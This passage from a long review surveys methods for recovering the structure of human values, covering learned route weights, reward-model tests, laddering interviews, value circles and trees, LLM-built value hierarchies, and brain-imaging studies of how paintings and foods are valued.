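The number is 0.5 when the two routes are equally good and approaches 1 as the first route's advantage grows. These numbers contain more information than a preference alone. Knowing only that one road is more comfortable than another does not show how much time the extra comfort is worth.

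In one test, the program recovered the weights that simulated firefighters gave to professional caution and to saving people whatever the risk, to within about 0.002. In the other, drivers chose routes across a map of part of Shanghai, giving different weights to fuel, comfort and time. The program learned to choose the same routes as each driver, apart from ties, but got some of their weights wrong.

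| One driver | Fuel | Comfort | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

This driver did not care about fuel at all. But driving on fast roads in the simulation also used less fuel, so a driver who cared a little about fuel would have taken the same routes. The learned weights ranked random pairs of routes, including routes the driver would never take, correctly 95 per cent of the time. A researcher who saw only these results would have had little reason to doubt the weights.

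The method also requires people to supply the list of values in advance and agree on what each one means. It assumes that a route's score on a value is the sum of its roads' scores, so it can't represent a driver who wanted a change from yesterday's route. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call their hierarchy "flat" and suggest adding a tree of general and specific values. They have not yet tested the method on real people's sequences of actions.

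Another way to check a learned structure is to show it to the person whose choices it was learned from. *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* (2019) describes a program that asks someone to choose between pairs of cars and then draws a tree of her priorities. She can say, for example, that the purchase price should rank above the number of seats, and the program revises the tree. This could catch mistakes that would remain after collecting more choices of the same kind, if she knows her own priorities.

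### Changing one component

The driver's true and learned weights would lead to different choices if fuel and time no longer rose and fell together. Suppose the city opens a steep new road that saves one unit of time, uses four more units of fuel, and is equally comfortable. By the true weights, the road is better by 0.67, so the driver takes it. By the learned weights, it gains 0.45 for time and loses 4 × 0.15 = 0.60 for fuel, so the program predicts that the driver will avoid it. The driver's choice would reveal the error in the learned weights, which more trips on the old roads could not do because fuel and time rose and fell together there.

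Testing a model on more cases like those it has already seen cannot settle whether it has recovered someone's values. A sharper test is to change one component, keep the others fixed, and check whether the model's predictions change as people's responses do.

Suppose one reward model gives a reply a point for each correct fact, and another gives it a point for every 50 words. In the training data, every reply happens to contain one correct fact per 50 words.

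| Reply | Score for facts | Score for length |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words, four facts | 4 | 4 |
| 300 words, six facts | 6 | 6 |
| 300 words, four facts | 4 | 6 |

Both models fit the first two rows perfectly. The last row is the first reply with 100 words of padding added. If raters still give it a 4, they were responding to the facts, and if they give it a 6, they were responding to the length. A 5 would suggest that they care about both, which neither model predicts. The researcher should write down each model's prediction before collecting the new ratings, since almost any result is easy to explain afterwards.

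The size of the change matters as well as its direction. A model that gave the padded reply 4.1 and one that gave it 5.9 would both predict a rise, but their estimates of how much people value length could not both be correct. The researcher should also check that nothing else has changed. Padding can make a reply harder to read, so a lower rating might mean that people dislike unclear writing rather than length.

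Researchers have also changed components inside the models. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature in SARM. This raised the scores of safe answers to dangerous questions and left the scores of other replies about the same. Wang and colleagues removed experts one at a time, testing each removal on the examples where that expert mattered most. The model's choice changed in only about 1 per cent of cases on general prompts and 7 per cent on Reddit, so the other experts could usually make up for the missing one.

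These experiments show what a part does in the model, but not whether people have a matching part. To test that, researchers would need to make a similar change in people. For example, they could tell raters that children will read the replies, which should make safety matter more. If SARM's safety feature matches something in the raters, increasing its weight should change the model's scores for the same replies whose ratings changed, and by similar relative amounts. Researchers could also ask raters to ignore formatting and compare the effect with that of removing the model's formatting experts.

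A model can pass such a test and still have the wrong structure, because each test can distinguish only between structures that predict different results. Padding a reply, for example, would not show whether people like facts for themselves or because facts help them make decisions. A researcher could test that by offering the same facts to people who have already decided. No gift to the cousin would show whether Ruth cares about him directly or only because of her friend, but a quarrel between the cousin and the friend could.

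## What interviews, questionnaires and texts show about the structure of values

A researcher could ask Ruth why she cares about the cousin instead of waiting for a quarrel. Market researchers have asked people such questions since the 1970s, psychologists have asked them to rate and compare long lists of values, and computer scientists now look for values in what people write online. What people say and write can reveal reasons that their ordinary choices do not. But people may be wrong about their reasons, and the way researchers collect or analyse the answers can add structure that isn't in the values themselves.

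### Asking why

According to Jonathan Gutman's means–end theory (1982), people choose products for attributes such as taste, want those attributes for their consequences, and want the consequences because of personal values. Laddering is an interview technique for tracing these links. The interviewer keeps asking "Why is that important to you?" until the answers stop. Reynolds and Gutman (1988), in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*, give an example from a study of salty snacks. One woman's answers formed this ladder:

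flavoured chip → strong taste → eats less → doesn't get fat → better figure → self-esteem

As in Keeney's road safety example, some links don't connect a means to an end. The link between flavoured chips and a strong taste, for instance, connects a product to one of its features.

People often run out of answers early. One man drank wine coolers, a mix of wine and fruit juice, after work because he liked the full-bodied taste. When the interviewer asked why a satisfying drink was important, he said he just enjoyed it. The interviewer then asked what he would drink if he had no wine cooler. He said he would probably have a light beer, but he found it hard to stop drinking beer, so he would fall asleep early and miss the chance to talk to his wife. Reynolds and Gutman summarize his answers as a ladder from taste and low alcohol up to a good family life.

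They regard this as a way past a block. But the interviewer had changed the question from why the man liked a satisfying drink to why he preferred coolers to beer. His new answers were about how much he drank, so they don't explain why he liked the taste. A hedonist could say that "I just enjoy it" had already ended the chain. An interviewer who treats that answer as a block will rarely find that people value simple pleasures for their own sake, so laddering is a poor way to estimate how much of human value is higher-order.

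Another person saw no benefit in a cooler's bubbles. The interviewer said nothing, and after a pause the person decided that the bubbles made the drink refreshing, and later that it was like a reward for finishing a chore. The silence may have given this person time to find a real reason or pressured them to invent one, and we can't tell which from the transcript.

### From ladders to a map

Reynolds and Gutman usually get two or three ladders from about three-quarters of the people they interview, and no more than one from the rest. To combine the ladders, researchers give similar answers the same code, count how often one code leads to another, and draw the links that reach a cut-off. With 50 to 60 people, the cut-off is usually three to five mentions.

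Suppose eight concertgoers take part and the cut-off is four. Four say that premieres surprise them and that surprises give them something to talk about. The other four say that Haydn's jokes surprise them and that surprises make them feel alive. All four links reach the cut-off, though a cut-off of five would exclude them all and leave the map blank. The map therefore contains a path from premieres through surprise to feeling alive, although nobody described that path. Reynolds and Gutman acknowledge that a chain on the map need not match any one person's ladder.

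How researchers count and group answers also affects the map. Kilwinger and van Dam (2021), in *Methodological considerations on the means-end chain analysis revisited*, analysed interviews with 31 Ugandan banana farmers in several ways. When a farmer makes the same link in three ladders, some researchers count it three times and others once, and software packages also differ on this. Researchers must also decide whether to treat "dark peel" and "light peel" as separate answers or group them under "peel colour". Kilwinger and van Dam found that both decisions changed the results and concluded that the best method depends on what the researcher wants to know.

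A reason someone never mentions may still matter to them. Kilwinger and van Dam imagine two groups of farmers who want to use less pesticide. One group mentions money and health, and the other mentions only money. The second group may care less about health, or they may not know that pesticides can be harmful. As with Miriam's vaccination, one has to know what people believe before inferring what they value.

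### Whether the links run one way

Laddering can't easily show whether the links also run downwards, because the interviewer always asks for a higher reason. Van Rekom and Wierenga (2002), in *Means-End Relations*, tested this with a questionnaire. They first held laddering interviews with 20 Dutch students about choosing an employer and took the 11 most common ends. They then asked other students whether each end leads to each of the others, for example whether feeling fine leads to personal development and vice versa. A total of 136 students answered all 110 questions.

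The odds that a student said yes to a link were on average about 3.3 times as high when the student had also said yes to the reverse link, whereas in a strict hierarchy they would be lower. This estimate allows for some students saying yes more often than others, and for some goals being more popular as means or as ends. About 56 per cent of the students leaned towards two-way links and 36 per cent towards one-way links, but few individual results were clearly different from chance. A second study, of employees at a software company, also found two-way links. In the 2007 published version, *On the hierarchical nature of means-end relationships in laddering data*, van Rekom and Wierenga conclude that a network may describe such answers better than a hierarchy.

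Students who filled in a grid of 110 boxes, instead of having an hour's conversation, may have ticked pairs that merely seemed to go together. Phillips and Reynolds (2009), in *A hard look at hard laddering*, examined whether researchers had disagreed about the hierarchy because some of their methods broke the assumptions of laddering.

Two-way links are also compatible with a hierarchy of terminal and instrumental values. Suppose feeling fine is worth 6 to a student in itself, personal development is worth nothing in itself, and each makes the other 50 percentage points more likely. By de Font-Reaulx's formula, with the absence of either worth zero,

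V(feeling fine) = 6 + 0.5 × V(development)

V(development) = 0 + 0.5 × V(feeling fine)

The solution is 8 for feeling fine and 4 for development. The student would be right to say that each leads to the other, but only feeling fine is an end. The questionnaire asked what leads to what, so the answers do not show which things a person would still want if they led to nothing else.

### Circles and trees

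The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that people everywhere share ten basic values, arranged in a circle so that neighbouring values are compatible and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. As Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Growth First, Care Second?*, the ten values lie along two dimensions. One runs from openness to change to conservation, which includes security and tradition, and the other runs from self-enhancement to self-transcendence, which includes concern for others. Bilsky and Janik, in *Commonalities of values and motives*, tested these oppositions on 17 motives that Henry Murray described in 1938. They used correlations from 15 samples and report that the motives fit Schwartz's scheme.

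Other psychologists describe the structure as a tree. In *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives*, Talevich, Read and colleagues (2017) collected 161 motives from earlier research and had people judge how similar they were. The motives formed groups within larger groups, with Meaning, Communion and Agency at the top.

These results need not conflict, because Schwartz's questionnaires measure how important each value is to a person, while Talevich and colleagues asked which motives resemble each other. Revenge and forgiveness are both responses to being wronged, so people might judge them fairly similar, but few people would put both among their guiding principles. Neither kind of data directly shows how one person would trade one value against another, which the test for a separable group requires.

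The shape also depends on the statistical method. Schwartz's circle comes from multidimensional scaling, which draws each value as a point on a map so that the distances between points match the data as closely as possible. Talevich and colleagues used cluster analysis. Hierarchical clustering, the usual method for building a tree, repeatedly joins the two closest items or groups until everything is in one tree. It produces a tree from any data, including data that form a perfect circle.

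Suppose neighbours on Schwartz's circle are 1 apart and opposites are 1.4 apart, except that a small measurement error puts openness and self-enhancement only 0.9 apart. The method joins these two first, then conservation and self-transcendence, and finally the two pairs. If it measures the distance between groups by averaging, the tree gives these distances:

| Pair | Place on the circle | Measured distance | Distance in the tree |
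|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, self-enhancement | Neighbours | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Conservation, self-transcendence | Neighbours | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Openness, self-transcendence | Neighbours | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Self-enhancement, conservation | Neighbours | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Openness, conservation | Opposites | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Self-enhancement, self-transcendence | Opposites | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The tree puts openness as far from its neighbour, self-transcendence, as from its opposite, conservation, even though it looks sensible. If the error had instead brought openness closer to self-transcendence, the tree would have had different branches. The distances in the last two columns would match if the values formed this kind of tree, so you can see the problem by comparing them.

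Scaling can mislead in the opposite way. Four points on a flat map cannot all be the same distance apart, so the map must distort the distances between four equally distant values. The map with the smallest squared errors puts them at the corners of a square, which makes two pairs look like opposites. A single map is therefore weak evidence that values form a circle. The evidence is stronger when the same values appear opposite each other in many samples, as Bilsky and Janik report.

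Factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer alike, produces a list of motives. *Motives validation*, a data record from a survey of 500 people in the UK, reports evidence for 14 of the 15 motives that the researchers had deduced from evolutionary theory. The 14 include curiosity, play and creating things, but not comfort. The researchers suggest that comfort may involve satisfying specific bodily needs rather than a cluster of related activities. Its absence therefore isn't evidence that people don't value it. Neuroscience News' *15 Key Motives Drive Human Behavior* describes a web of motives, produced by network analysis, in which status and play are central. Counting the motives found in such surveys can't show how much of human value is higher-order, because the researchers chose what to ask about.

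### Goals as programs

People can also state a structure directly when they invent a goal. Davidson and colleagues asked people to invent games and translated the games into short programs made from reusable parts. A game might give one point for each ball thrown into a bin from behind a line, and two points if the ball bounced off a wall first. They then built a model that combined such parts into new games, and other people rated the results. The model's games received ratings similar to those of people's games when they were of the same kinds.

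A program can include relations that a sum of separate moments leaves out, such as requiring events to happen in a certain order or rewarding improvement by subtracting the last round's score from this round's. Because the players state the rules themselves, the researchers also avoid some of the ambiguity in Ruth's concert ratings. They still have to choose the programming language, and many different programs would agree on the score of every throw. The ratings show that the model combines the parts sensibly, but people may not store goals in anything like this code. The rules also leave out why anyone wants to play, whether for the challenge, the company or the chance to show off.

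### Hierarchies built from text

Chen and colleagues used 5,728 dilemmas from posts on four Reddit forums where people ask for advice. In one, someone is deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. The language model GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, in this case fulfilment and stability. It named 2,288 different values in total. The researchers grouped these by similarity of meaning and had GPT-4o name each group, then grouped the groups in the same way. For example, "perseverance in love" went into "loyalty in relationship", then "commitment", and finally the top-level value "benevolence and connection". The other top-level values are security and stability, achievement and impact, and exploration and growth.

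The researchers chose the number of levels and the number of values at the top. Each level had to shrink by the same factor, which for four levels and four top values is

(4 ÷ 2,288)^(1/3) ≈ 0.12

This gives about 276 groups, then 33, then 4. Merging groups with similar names leaves 175, 33 and 4. Asking for six top-level values would have produced about six.

Two of the researchers checked the tree by sorting 458 of the lowest-level values into the four top groups by hand. They agreed on 92 per cent, and the tree matched 97 per cent of those shared answers. So the four groups are clear enough for people to use, but many other sets of groups would be too. Chen and colleagues also point out that their four values resemble Schwartz's. But GPT-4o named both the values and the groups, and it was probably trained on a great deal of text about Schwartz's theory, so the two schemes are less independent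 than they seem.

The dilemmas contain evidence about trade-offs, but the tree does not use it. On the women's advice forum, one of the five most common conflicts was between security and stability, which the tree groups together at the top. Two values can mean nearly the same thing and still favor different choices. The method also allows only one value for each option, although someone might move to a city for both work and friends.

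*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) started from existing hierarchies instead. Seven language models voted on where each of many texts belonged in four schemes: Schwartz's values, a theory of moral foundations, a list of duties and a list of rights. The researchers then trained a network to give similar internal representations to texts on the same branch. Its representations matched the hierarchies much better than earlier networks' representations did, but this shows only that the network learned the hierarchies it was trained on.

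They also used the network to build value profiles of 22 demographic groups from a small share of their answers to opinion surveys. Given these profiles, three language models correctly predicted each group's most common answers 56 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with 51 to 57 per cent when given only the group's name. For regional groups, two of the three models did worse with the profiles. A profile lists how strongly a group holds each value, so even a large improvement would not show that the groups' values form the tree.

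In another experiment, which comes closer to testing structure, Kim and colleagues told language models to write as someone who valued caring and dependability. The replies expressed about as much benevolence as when they asked for benevolence directly. But when they asked for less of two opposed values, such as conformity and hedonism, one often fell sharply while the other barely changed. These results suggest that language models have learned which values people describe as parts of others and which they describe as rivals, but they don't show whether people's own values are connected in this way.

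Measuring values in text is also difficult. When several models scored how strongly texts supported or opposed a value, their scores for 48 per cent of the texts conflicted on whether the text was for or against it. The figure fell to 29 per cent when the models ranked texts against one another instead.

Simulations of individual people use much more text about each person. In 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed about a thousand Americans for two hours each and had a language model use the transcripts to answer survey questions in their place. The model matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as they matched their own two weeks later. For someone who repeated 80 per cent of their answers, for example, the model would be right about 68 per cent of the time. Later tests of such "digital twins" have found weaker results. A model can also predict many answers from a person's age, job and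 religion without having learned what she values or why. As with reward models, changing one thing in her circumstances would be a better test of whether it has learned this.

### Values as concepts learned from language

Text would be an especially good source of evidence about values if values were largely linguistic. One hypothesis is that human values are mainly abstract concepts, such as justice and loyalty, which people learn from what others say and write. On this hypothesis, the brain learns to predict what it will see and hear, and so comes to represent related concepts in similar ways, as language models do. A separate system attaches reward to some of these concepts, and the reward spreads to similar ones. Someone who likes one policy and keeps hearing it mentioned with another may come to like the other too, even if neither implies the other.

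On this view, rewards such as food and warmth drive people when these things are scarce. People who have enough of them rely more on their culture's ideas of what they should do. A language model trained on human writing should pick up much the same ideas, so recovering them would be fairly easy. Getting an AI system to act on them reliably would be harder. The hypothesis is speculative, and much of the neuroscience behind it is uncertain.

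In *The psychology of ultimate values*, Rigoli (2021) gives a more precise account of how an abstract value could grow out of simpler rewards. He imagines Alexander the Great choosing between three aims in life. The table gives the chance, in each of three places, that following each aim brings a basic reward such as admiration or pleasure. The averages assume that Alexander spends equal time in each place.

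| Aim | Battlefield | Palace | City square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Philosophy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Luxury | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.37 |

Alexander first chooses conquest as a means, because it is the most rewarding choice overall. In Rigoli's theory, he then comes to pursue it for its own sake, even in the palace, where luxury would be more rewarding.

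If Rigoli is right, a ladder shows basic rewards serving a higher value, even though the person learned that value through basic rewards. Asked why he eats, Alexander might say that he needs strength for battle, and that he fights to conquer. But on this theory, he came to value conquest because it brought him admiration and other basic rewards. An interviewer who kept asking why might learn his ultimate goal but not how he acquired it. Rigoli's numbers are only illustrative, and he did not fit the theory to data.

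One critic of the linguistic hypothesis doubts that words have such a special role. Many words have two meanings, and people can easily value one and not the other. Some people find it hard to put their values into words, and people differ in how much they think in words. The critic also considers impressing one's friends as basic a reward as eating when hungry. The reply is that "linguistic" refers to abstract concepts in general, most of which match words fairly well. This broader meaning makes the hypothesis more plausible but weakens the case for recovering values from text, since concepts that people can't put into words will leave fewer traces in their writing. Another critic worries that a system trained on what people say would learn the values that spread well in a society and miss other things its members care about.

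People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers ask someone which of two faces is more attractive and then secretly hand over the photograph of the other. Many people don't notice, and they explain their "choice" by describing features of the face they rejected. A model trained on these explanations would learn reasons that could not have produced the choices. But picking a face takes only a few seconds, and people may know more about why they value their families or their work.

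Although explanations can be unreliable, choices alone leave out too much. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept, because it means only that one option is in some way better than another. "Helpful" is thicker, because to judge whether an action was helpful, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed. Ruth's choices might show which actions she prefers, but not that she judges them by whether they are helpful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions contain enough information to recover such concepts, and suggest that language models could supply them, because these models learn how people use the words.

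Some psychologists think the reasons people give do not usually cause their actions, though reasons can still justify what people do. Text may therefore be a better guide to what people would endorse than to what moves them. The man who drank wine coolers first said that he just enjoyed them, and later that they left him awake to talk to his wife. Both may be true, and an interviewer could find out more by giving him a month's supply of alcohol-free beer. If he mainly wants to stay awake, he should be content with the beer, but if he drinks coolers for the taste, he will probably go back to them.

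## What brain recordings show about how value is built

The man who drank wine coolers could report only the reasons that came to mind. Brain recordings don't depend on what people can put into words, so they might reveal steps between seeing something and liking it that people aren't aware of. Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen to estimate roughly how active each part of the brain is. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons, and measures each voxel every few seconds.

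### A thousand paintings

In *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* (2023), Iigaya, Yi and colleagues had six people each rate 1,000 paintings in a scanner over four days. Each painting appeared for three seconds, and the person then scored it from 0 (not at all liked) to 3. The researchers scanned a few people for a long time to look for the same pattern in each brain separately.

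They used two models to predict the ratings. The first is a plain sum:

liking = w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f is a feature of the painting, and the weights represent a person's taste and stay the same for every painting. Software measured low-level features such as hue, contrast and blur. Thirteen people with experience in art scored four high-level features: how abstract or concrete a painting was, how dynamic or still, how hot or cold, and how positive or negative in mood. Mood is different from liking, since many people love Edvard Munch's *The Scream* even though its mood is negative.

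The second model was a deep neural network trained first to recognize objects in photographs and then to predict people's ratings of the paintings. The researchers did not specify which features it should use, but they had already found that some low-level features, such as average hue, were easier to read from its early layers, and some high-level ones, such as concreteness, from its later layers. Both models predicted all six people's ratings better than chance, with similar accuracy.

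The brain recordings showed a similar gradient. In early visual areas, which are the first to receive signals from the eyes, more voxels responded to low-level features than to high-level ones. The balance shifted towards high-level features further along the visual pathways, though less clearly in the upper pathway than in the lower one. The network's early layers also matched early visual areas best, and its later layers matched later areas. An untrained network with random weights did not reproduce this order, so layering alone is not enough to produce it.

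Beyond the visual areas, the gradient disappeared. The parietal cortex, near the top and back of the head, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, represented both kinds of feature about equally. The medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline, represented overall liking most strongly and tracked it in all six people.

To find where the brain might combine the features, Iigaya and colleagues removed the part of the signals that the features and ratings could explain. They then searched for voxels whose remaining activity rose and fell with that of the medial prefrontal cortex while a person looked at a painting. Many of the feature voxels in the parietal and lateral prefrontal cortex fit this pattern, but almost none in the visual areas did. This fits the idea that the medial prefrontal cortex combines features it receives from the parietal and lateral prefrontal cortex. But these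 are correlations, so they don't show which region influences which.

The visual gradient is weaker evidence about value than it may seem, because researchers already knew that the visual system builds complex features from simple ones when people recognize objects. Someone indifferent to art would probably show much the same gradient. The new finding is that features that predict liking also follow this gradient.

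### Sums and combinations

The first model has layered features but a flat aggregator, because it adds low-level and high-level features in one step. Like the sums fitted to the Moral Machine answers, it cannot represent interactions between features. For example, it cannot represent the taste of someone who likes abstract paintings when they are dynamic and concrete ones when they are still.

Iigaya and colleagues therefore added products of pairs of features to the model. In most of the six people, products of high-level features were correlated with activity in several brain regions, but the new terms improved predictions of the ratings only modestly. This suggests that a sum of features is close to right for paintings, at least with these features. Other combinations remain possible, because the researchers tested only products of two features and compressed those into a few summary quantities.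 Each person also rated each painting just once, so nobody knows how much of the unexplained variation is a real pattern and how much is inconsistency in people's ratings.

The weights on low-level and high-level features are hard to separate, like those on fuel and time for the driver in Shanghai, because the low-level features can predict much of what the high-level ones contribute. If paintings that people call hot tend to be red and orange, someone who likes hot paintings and someone who likes red ones would give similar ratings.

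The first model does not account for what a person saw before. It gives a Cubist portrait the same score whether the portrait comes first or follows ten others, so it cannot represent boredom with Cubism. Musical surprise and the prediction errors in the happiness formula both depend on what came before, and the painting study did not include any features of this kind.

### Nutrients, bundles and video games

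A similar study of food used components that are easier to name. In *Elucidating the underlying components of food valuation in the human orbitofrontal cortex*, Suzuki, Cross and O'Doherty had 23 hungry people bid up to $3 for each of 56 foods. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the food at that price rather than at their own bid, so they had no reason to bid less than the food was worth to them. After leaving the scanner, the participants estimated how much fat, carbohydrate, protein, vitamins, sugar and salt each food contained.

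The researchers compared all 64 combinations of these six estimates. A weighted sum of fat, carbohydrate, protein and vitamins predicted the bids best. People's beliefs mattered here, as they did with Miriam's vaccination. Their beliefs about nutrients predicted their bids better than the true amounts or calories did.

Suzuki and colleagues could tell whether a person valued a food more or less from activity in either the outer or the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes. They could decode the four nutrients only from the outer part, and a program trained to detect a nutrient there could not detect value. Activity in the two parts became more closely linked while people considered a food. The researchers suggest that the outer part represents the components of value and the inner part combines them.

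This is better evidence of recovery than an accurate prediction of bids, because the parts of the model have separate counterparts in the brain. But they may not be the right parts. *Preferences for fat, sugar, and oral-sensory food qualities in monkeys and humans* reports that the orbitofrontal cortex responds to how slippery fatty food feels in the mouth, so someone who seems to value fat may value a texture that usually comes with it. A slippery food without fat would test this. Adding the parts may also be slightly inaccurate. *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain* describes a later study in which people valued fat and carbohydrate together more than the sum of their separate values, as they may with chips.

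Cross (2022), in *The Neural Mechanisms of Value Construction*, studied the level above single items by asking people to value bundles. People valued a bundle at less than the sum of its items, so two snacks worth $2 each might be worth only $3 together. If this discount depends only on that sum, it doesn't change how bundles rank, so it can be detected from dollar bids, which compare each bundle with money, but not from choices between bundles.

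Several prefrontal regions used the same code for bundles as for single items, but adjusted it to the range of values on offer. Suppose single items are worth between $0 and $3, bundles are worth between $0 and $6, and the signal runs from 0 to 1 for both. A $3 snack would then produce a signal of 1, while a $3 bundle would produce a signal of 0.5. A researcher who treated the signal as an absolute measure of utility would wrongly conclude that the snack was worth twice as much as the bundle.

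Cross also scanned people while they played Atari games and compared their brain activity with a deep Q-network, the type of program whose map of *Space Invaders* interested Sotala. Features from the network's middle layers matched activity in the upper visual pathway and the back of the parietal cortex. These features leave out details that don't affect the game and emphasize those that do. *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* compared three such networks with the brains of people playing arcade games and also found similarities between their features.

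The games' scores defined the reward in advance, so the match between the network and the brain concerns how players turn a screen into useful actions, not why they enjoy playing. Cross also describes the network's features as complex and inscrutable, so a network can share features with the brain without providing a list of what people value.

### Signals for means and ends

A brain recording may not settle whether Ruth enjoys the tram or only wants the concert. A reward signal when she reached the hall would suggest that she valued arriving, but the brain may also produce one when a person completes a step towards something else.

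Suppose a courier is six steps from a parcel, and the parcel is eight steps from the customer. The parcel then moves so that it is nine steps from the courier and five from the customer. The whole trip is still 14 steps, but the first stage is longer. The move would cause no prediction error if the brain tracked only the final goal, but it would cause a negative one if the brain also tracked the subgoal of reaching the parcel.

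Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues used a delivery task to look for such signals, which *A neural model of hierarchical reinforcement learning* calls "pseudoreward". Diuk and colleagues used a two-level gambling task to see whether the brain could produce a separate prediction error for each level at once. According to *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*, the two studies support the existence of prediction errors for both subgoals and goals.

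These results are good evidence that the brain organizes actions in stages, which Cundy and Filan had to assume in their model of Wikispeedia players. But a pseudoreward for reaching the parcel works much like reward shaping, which moved Ruth's reward from the concert to the ride without changing what she did. Finding a reward signal at each stage therefore would not show that each stage was valued for its own sake.

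People can also acquire a goal by being told to pursue it. McDougle and colleagues reported reward responses to abstract images that people had merely been told were goals. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated an option's reward from its fit with the goal by asking people sometimes to pick the best option and sometimes the worst. In most earlier experiments, people had always looked for the best option, so the most rewarding one also fitted their goal best. The 2019 study found that fit with the goal mattered more than reward for both choices and brain activity. Some of the "value signals" in earlier studies may therefore have reflected only how well an option fitted the person's goal.

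*Stable and dynamic representations of value in the prefrontal cortex* (Enel, Wallis and Rich, 2020) describes an experiment in which two monkeys saw pictures that promised either juice or a longer bar on the screen. The monkeys exchanged the bar for juice every four trials, so it was a means to juice. The researchers recorded units, which were single neurons or small groups of them, in the orbitofrontal cortex and the nearby anterior cingulate cortex. Activity varied with the picture's value in 73 to 78 per cent of units, but with the type of reward in only 30 to 37 per cent. Taken together, the orbitofrontal units did reveal the type of reward soon after a picture appeared, but this information faded before the reward arrived.

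### Predicting preferences without choices

If value signals appear whenever people look at something, researchers might be able to learn preferences without asking for a choice. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith and colleagues (2014) recorded people's brain responses to items while they were not making decisions, then predicted what the same people would choose if given the choice. Their models also predicted choices for new items and new groups of people, accurately enough to show that the approach is feasible.

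Noise in the recordings limits how accurate such predictions can be. Suppose a decoder estimates how much more someone values one item than another, and both the estimates and the true differences follow bell curves centred on zero. If their correlation is 0.2, the decoder will pick the preferred item 56 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.5 gives 67 per cent, and even 0.9 gives only 86 per cent.

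Electrodes can decode value much more accurately than a scanner. Enel and colleagues identified which of four values a picture had with up to 93.5 per cent accuracy, a quarter of a second after it appeared. This required combining hundreds of units from many sessions, so it is not currently a practical way to learn what a particular person values.

Even a perfect decoder of this kind would show only which items people prefer. It might predict all of Ruth's concert ratings from her brain activity and still not show whether she loves improvement or dislikes high expectations. Decoding her memory of the last concert could help more. If that memory came to mind before each rating, we would know that she was making a comparison, but not yet which of the two rules described it.

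### A hidden utility function

One early hope was that the brain contains a consistent utility function that other processes obscure. Muehlhauser (2012), in *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, drew on a theory that three systems contribute to choice. The model-based system plans by predicting where actions will lead. The model-free system repeats actions that worked before. The Pavlovian system makes people automatically approach pleasant things and avoid unpleasant ones.

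Suppose an animal has learned to press a lever for cheese, and someone then poisons the cheese. The model-based system can compute that the lever is no longer worth pressing, but the model-free system keeps driving the animal to press it, because it stores the value of the action without representing the cheese. The Pavlovian system can make an animal walk towards food even when an experimenter has arranged for the food to move away as the animal approaches and come closer as it retreats.

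Muehlhauser thought that on reflection he might accept the model-based system's preferences as his values and reject the other two systems' as crude shortcuts. An AI system meant to act on people's considered wishes could then use only the model-based system's preferences. He warned that nobody knew how the three systems combine, or whether the model-based one has a coherent utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined someone objecting that "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" after those two had been discarded.

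Another reader worried that we might not enjoy living in a world built to satisfy our plans, if much of our fun comes from the other systems. That worry is reasonable, because the gamblers' happiness varied little with their winnings.

The systems are also hard to separate in the brain. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) found that a signal in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, mixed model-free and model-based predictions in about the proportions that best explained people's choices. They had expected the signal to reflect only model-free predictions. In *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026) studied this division in macaques by recording from both the prefrontal cortex and the striatum.

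A more recent framework, from work on the safety of brain-like AI, starts from innate rewards instead. A reader explains in a comment on Muehlhauser's post that a "Steering System" supplies low-level rewards and a "Learning System" forms concepts that help predict them. On this view, the Pavlovian system is the source of value, and the planner that Muehlhauser hoped to keep learns from it.

If this is right, researchers might infer the brain's reward function by studying the innate system, which could be much simpler than adult values. But they could not work out what Ruth cares about from the reward function alone. Someone who knew only that Rigoli's Alexander had an innate liking for admiration could not have predicted that he would come to value conquest rather than philosophy.

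### Value signals in much of the brain

The evidence so far seems to suggest a sequence in which sensory areas find features, other areas combine them, and the medial prefrontal cortex produces a value. But researchers find value signals almost everywhere they look, which complicates this account. Suzuki and colleagues could decode the value of food from all six regions they checked besides the orbitofrontal cortex, including the amygdala and the insula.

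Some of these signals may reflect features that correlate with value, rather than value itself. If Ruth likes blue paintings, a region that detects blue will be more active for the paintings she likes, even if it has nothing to do with liking. Iigaya and colleagues suggest that this explains some apparent value signals in sensory areas. To separate features from value, they propose changing the context so that the value changes but the features don't. For example, Ruth could judge the same paintings for her own wall and then as presents for a friend with different taste.

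Another explanation is that the brain has no separate stage for calculating value. Balasubramani, Moreno-Bote and Hayden (2018), in *Using a Simple Neural Network to Delineate Some Principles*, trained small networks to choose between two gambles. Each network received the prize and probability of each gamble, passed them through three layers of 20 units, and chose a gamble. On average, the networks chose the better gamble 85 per cent of the time.

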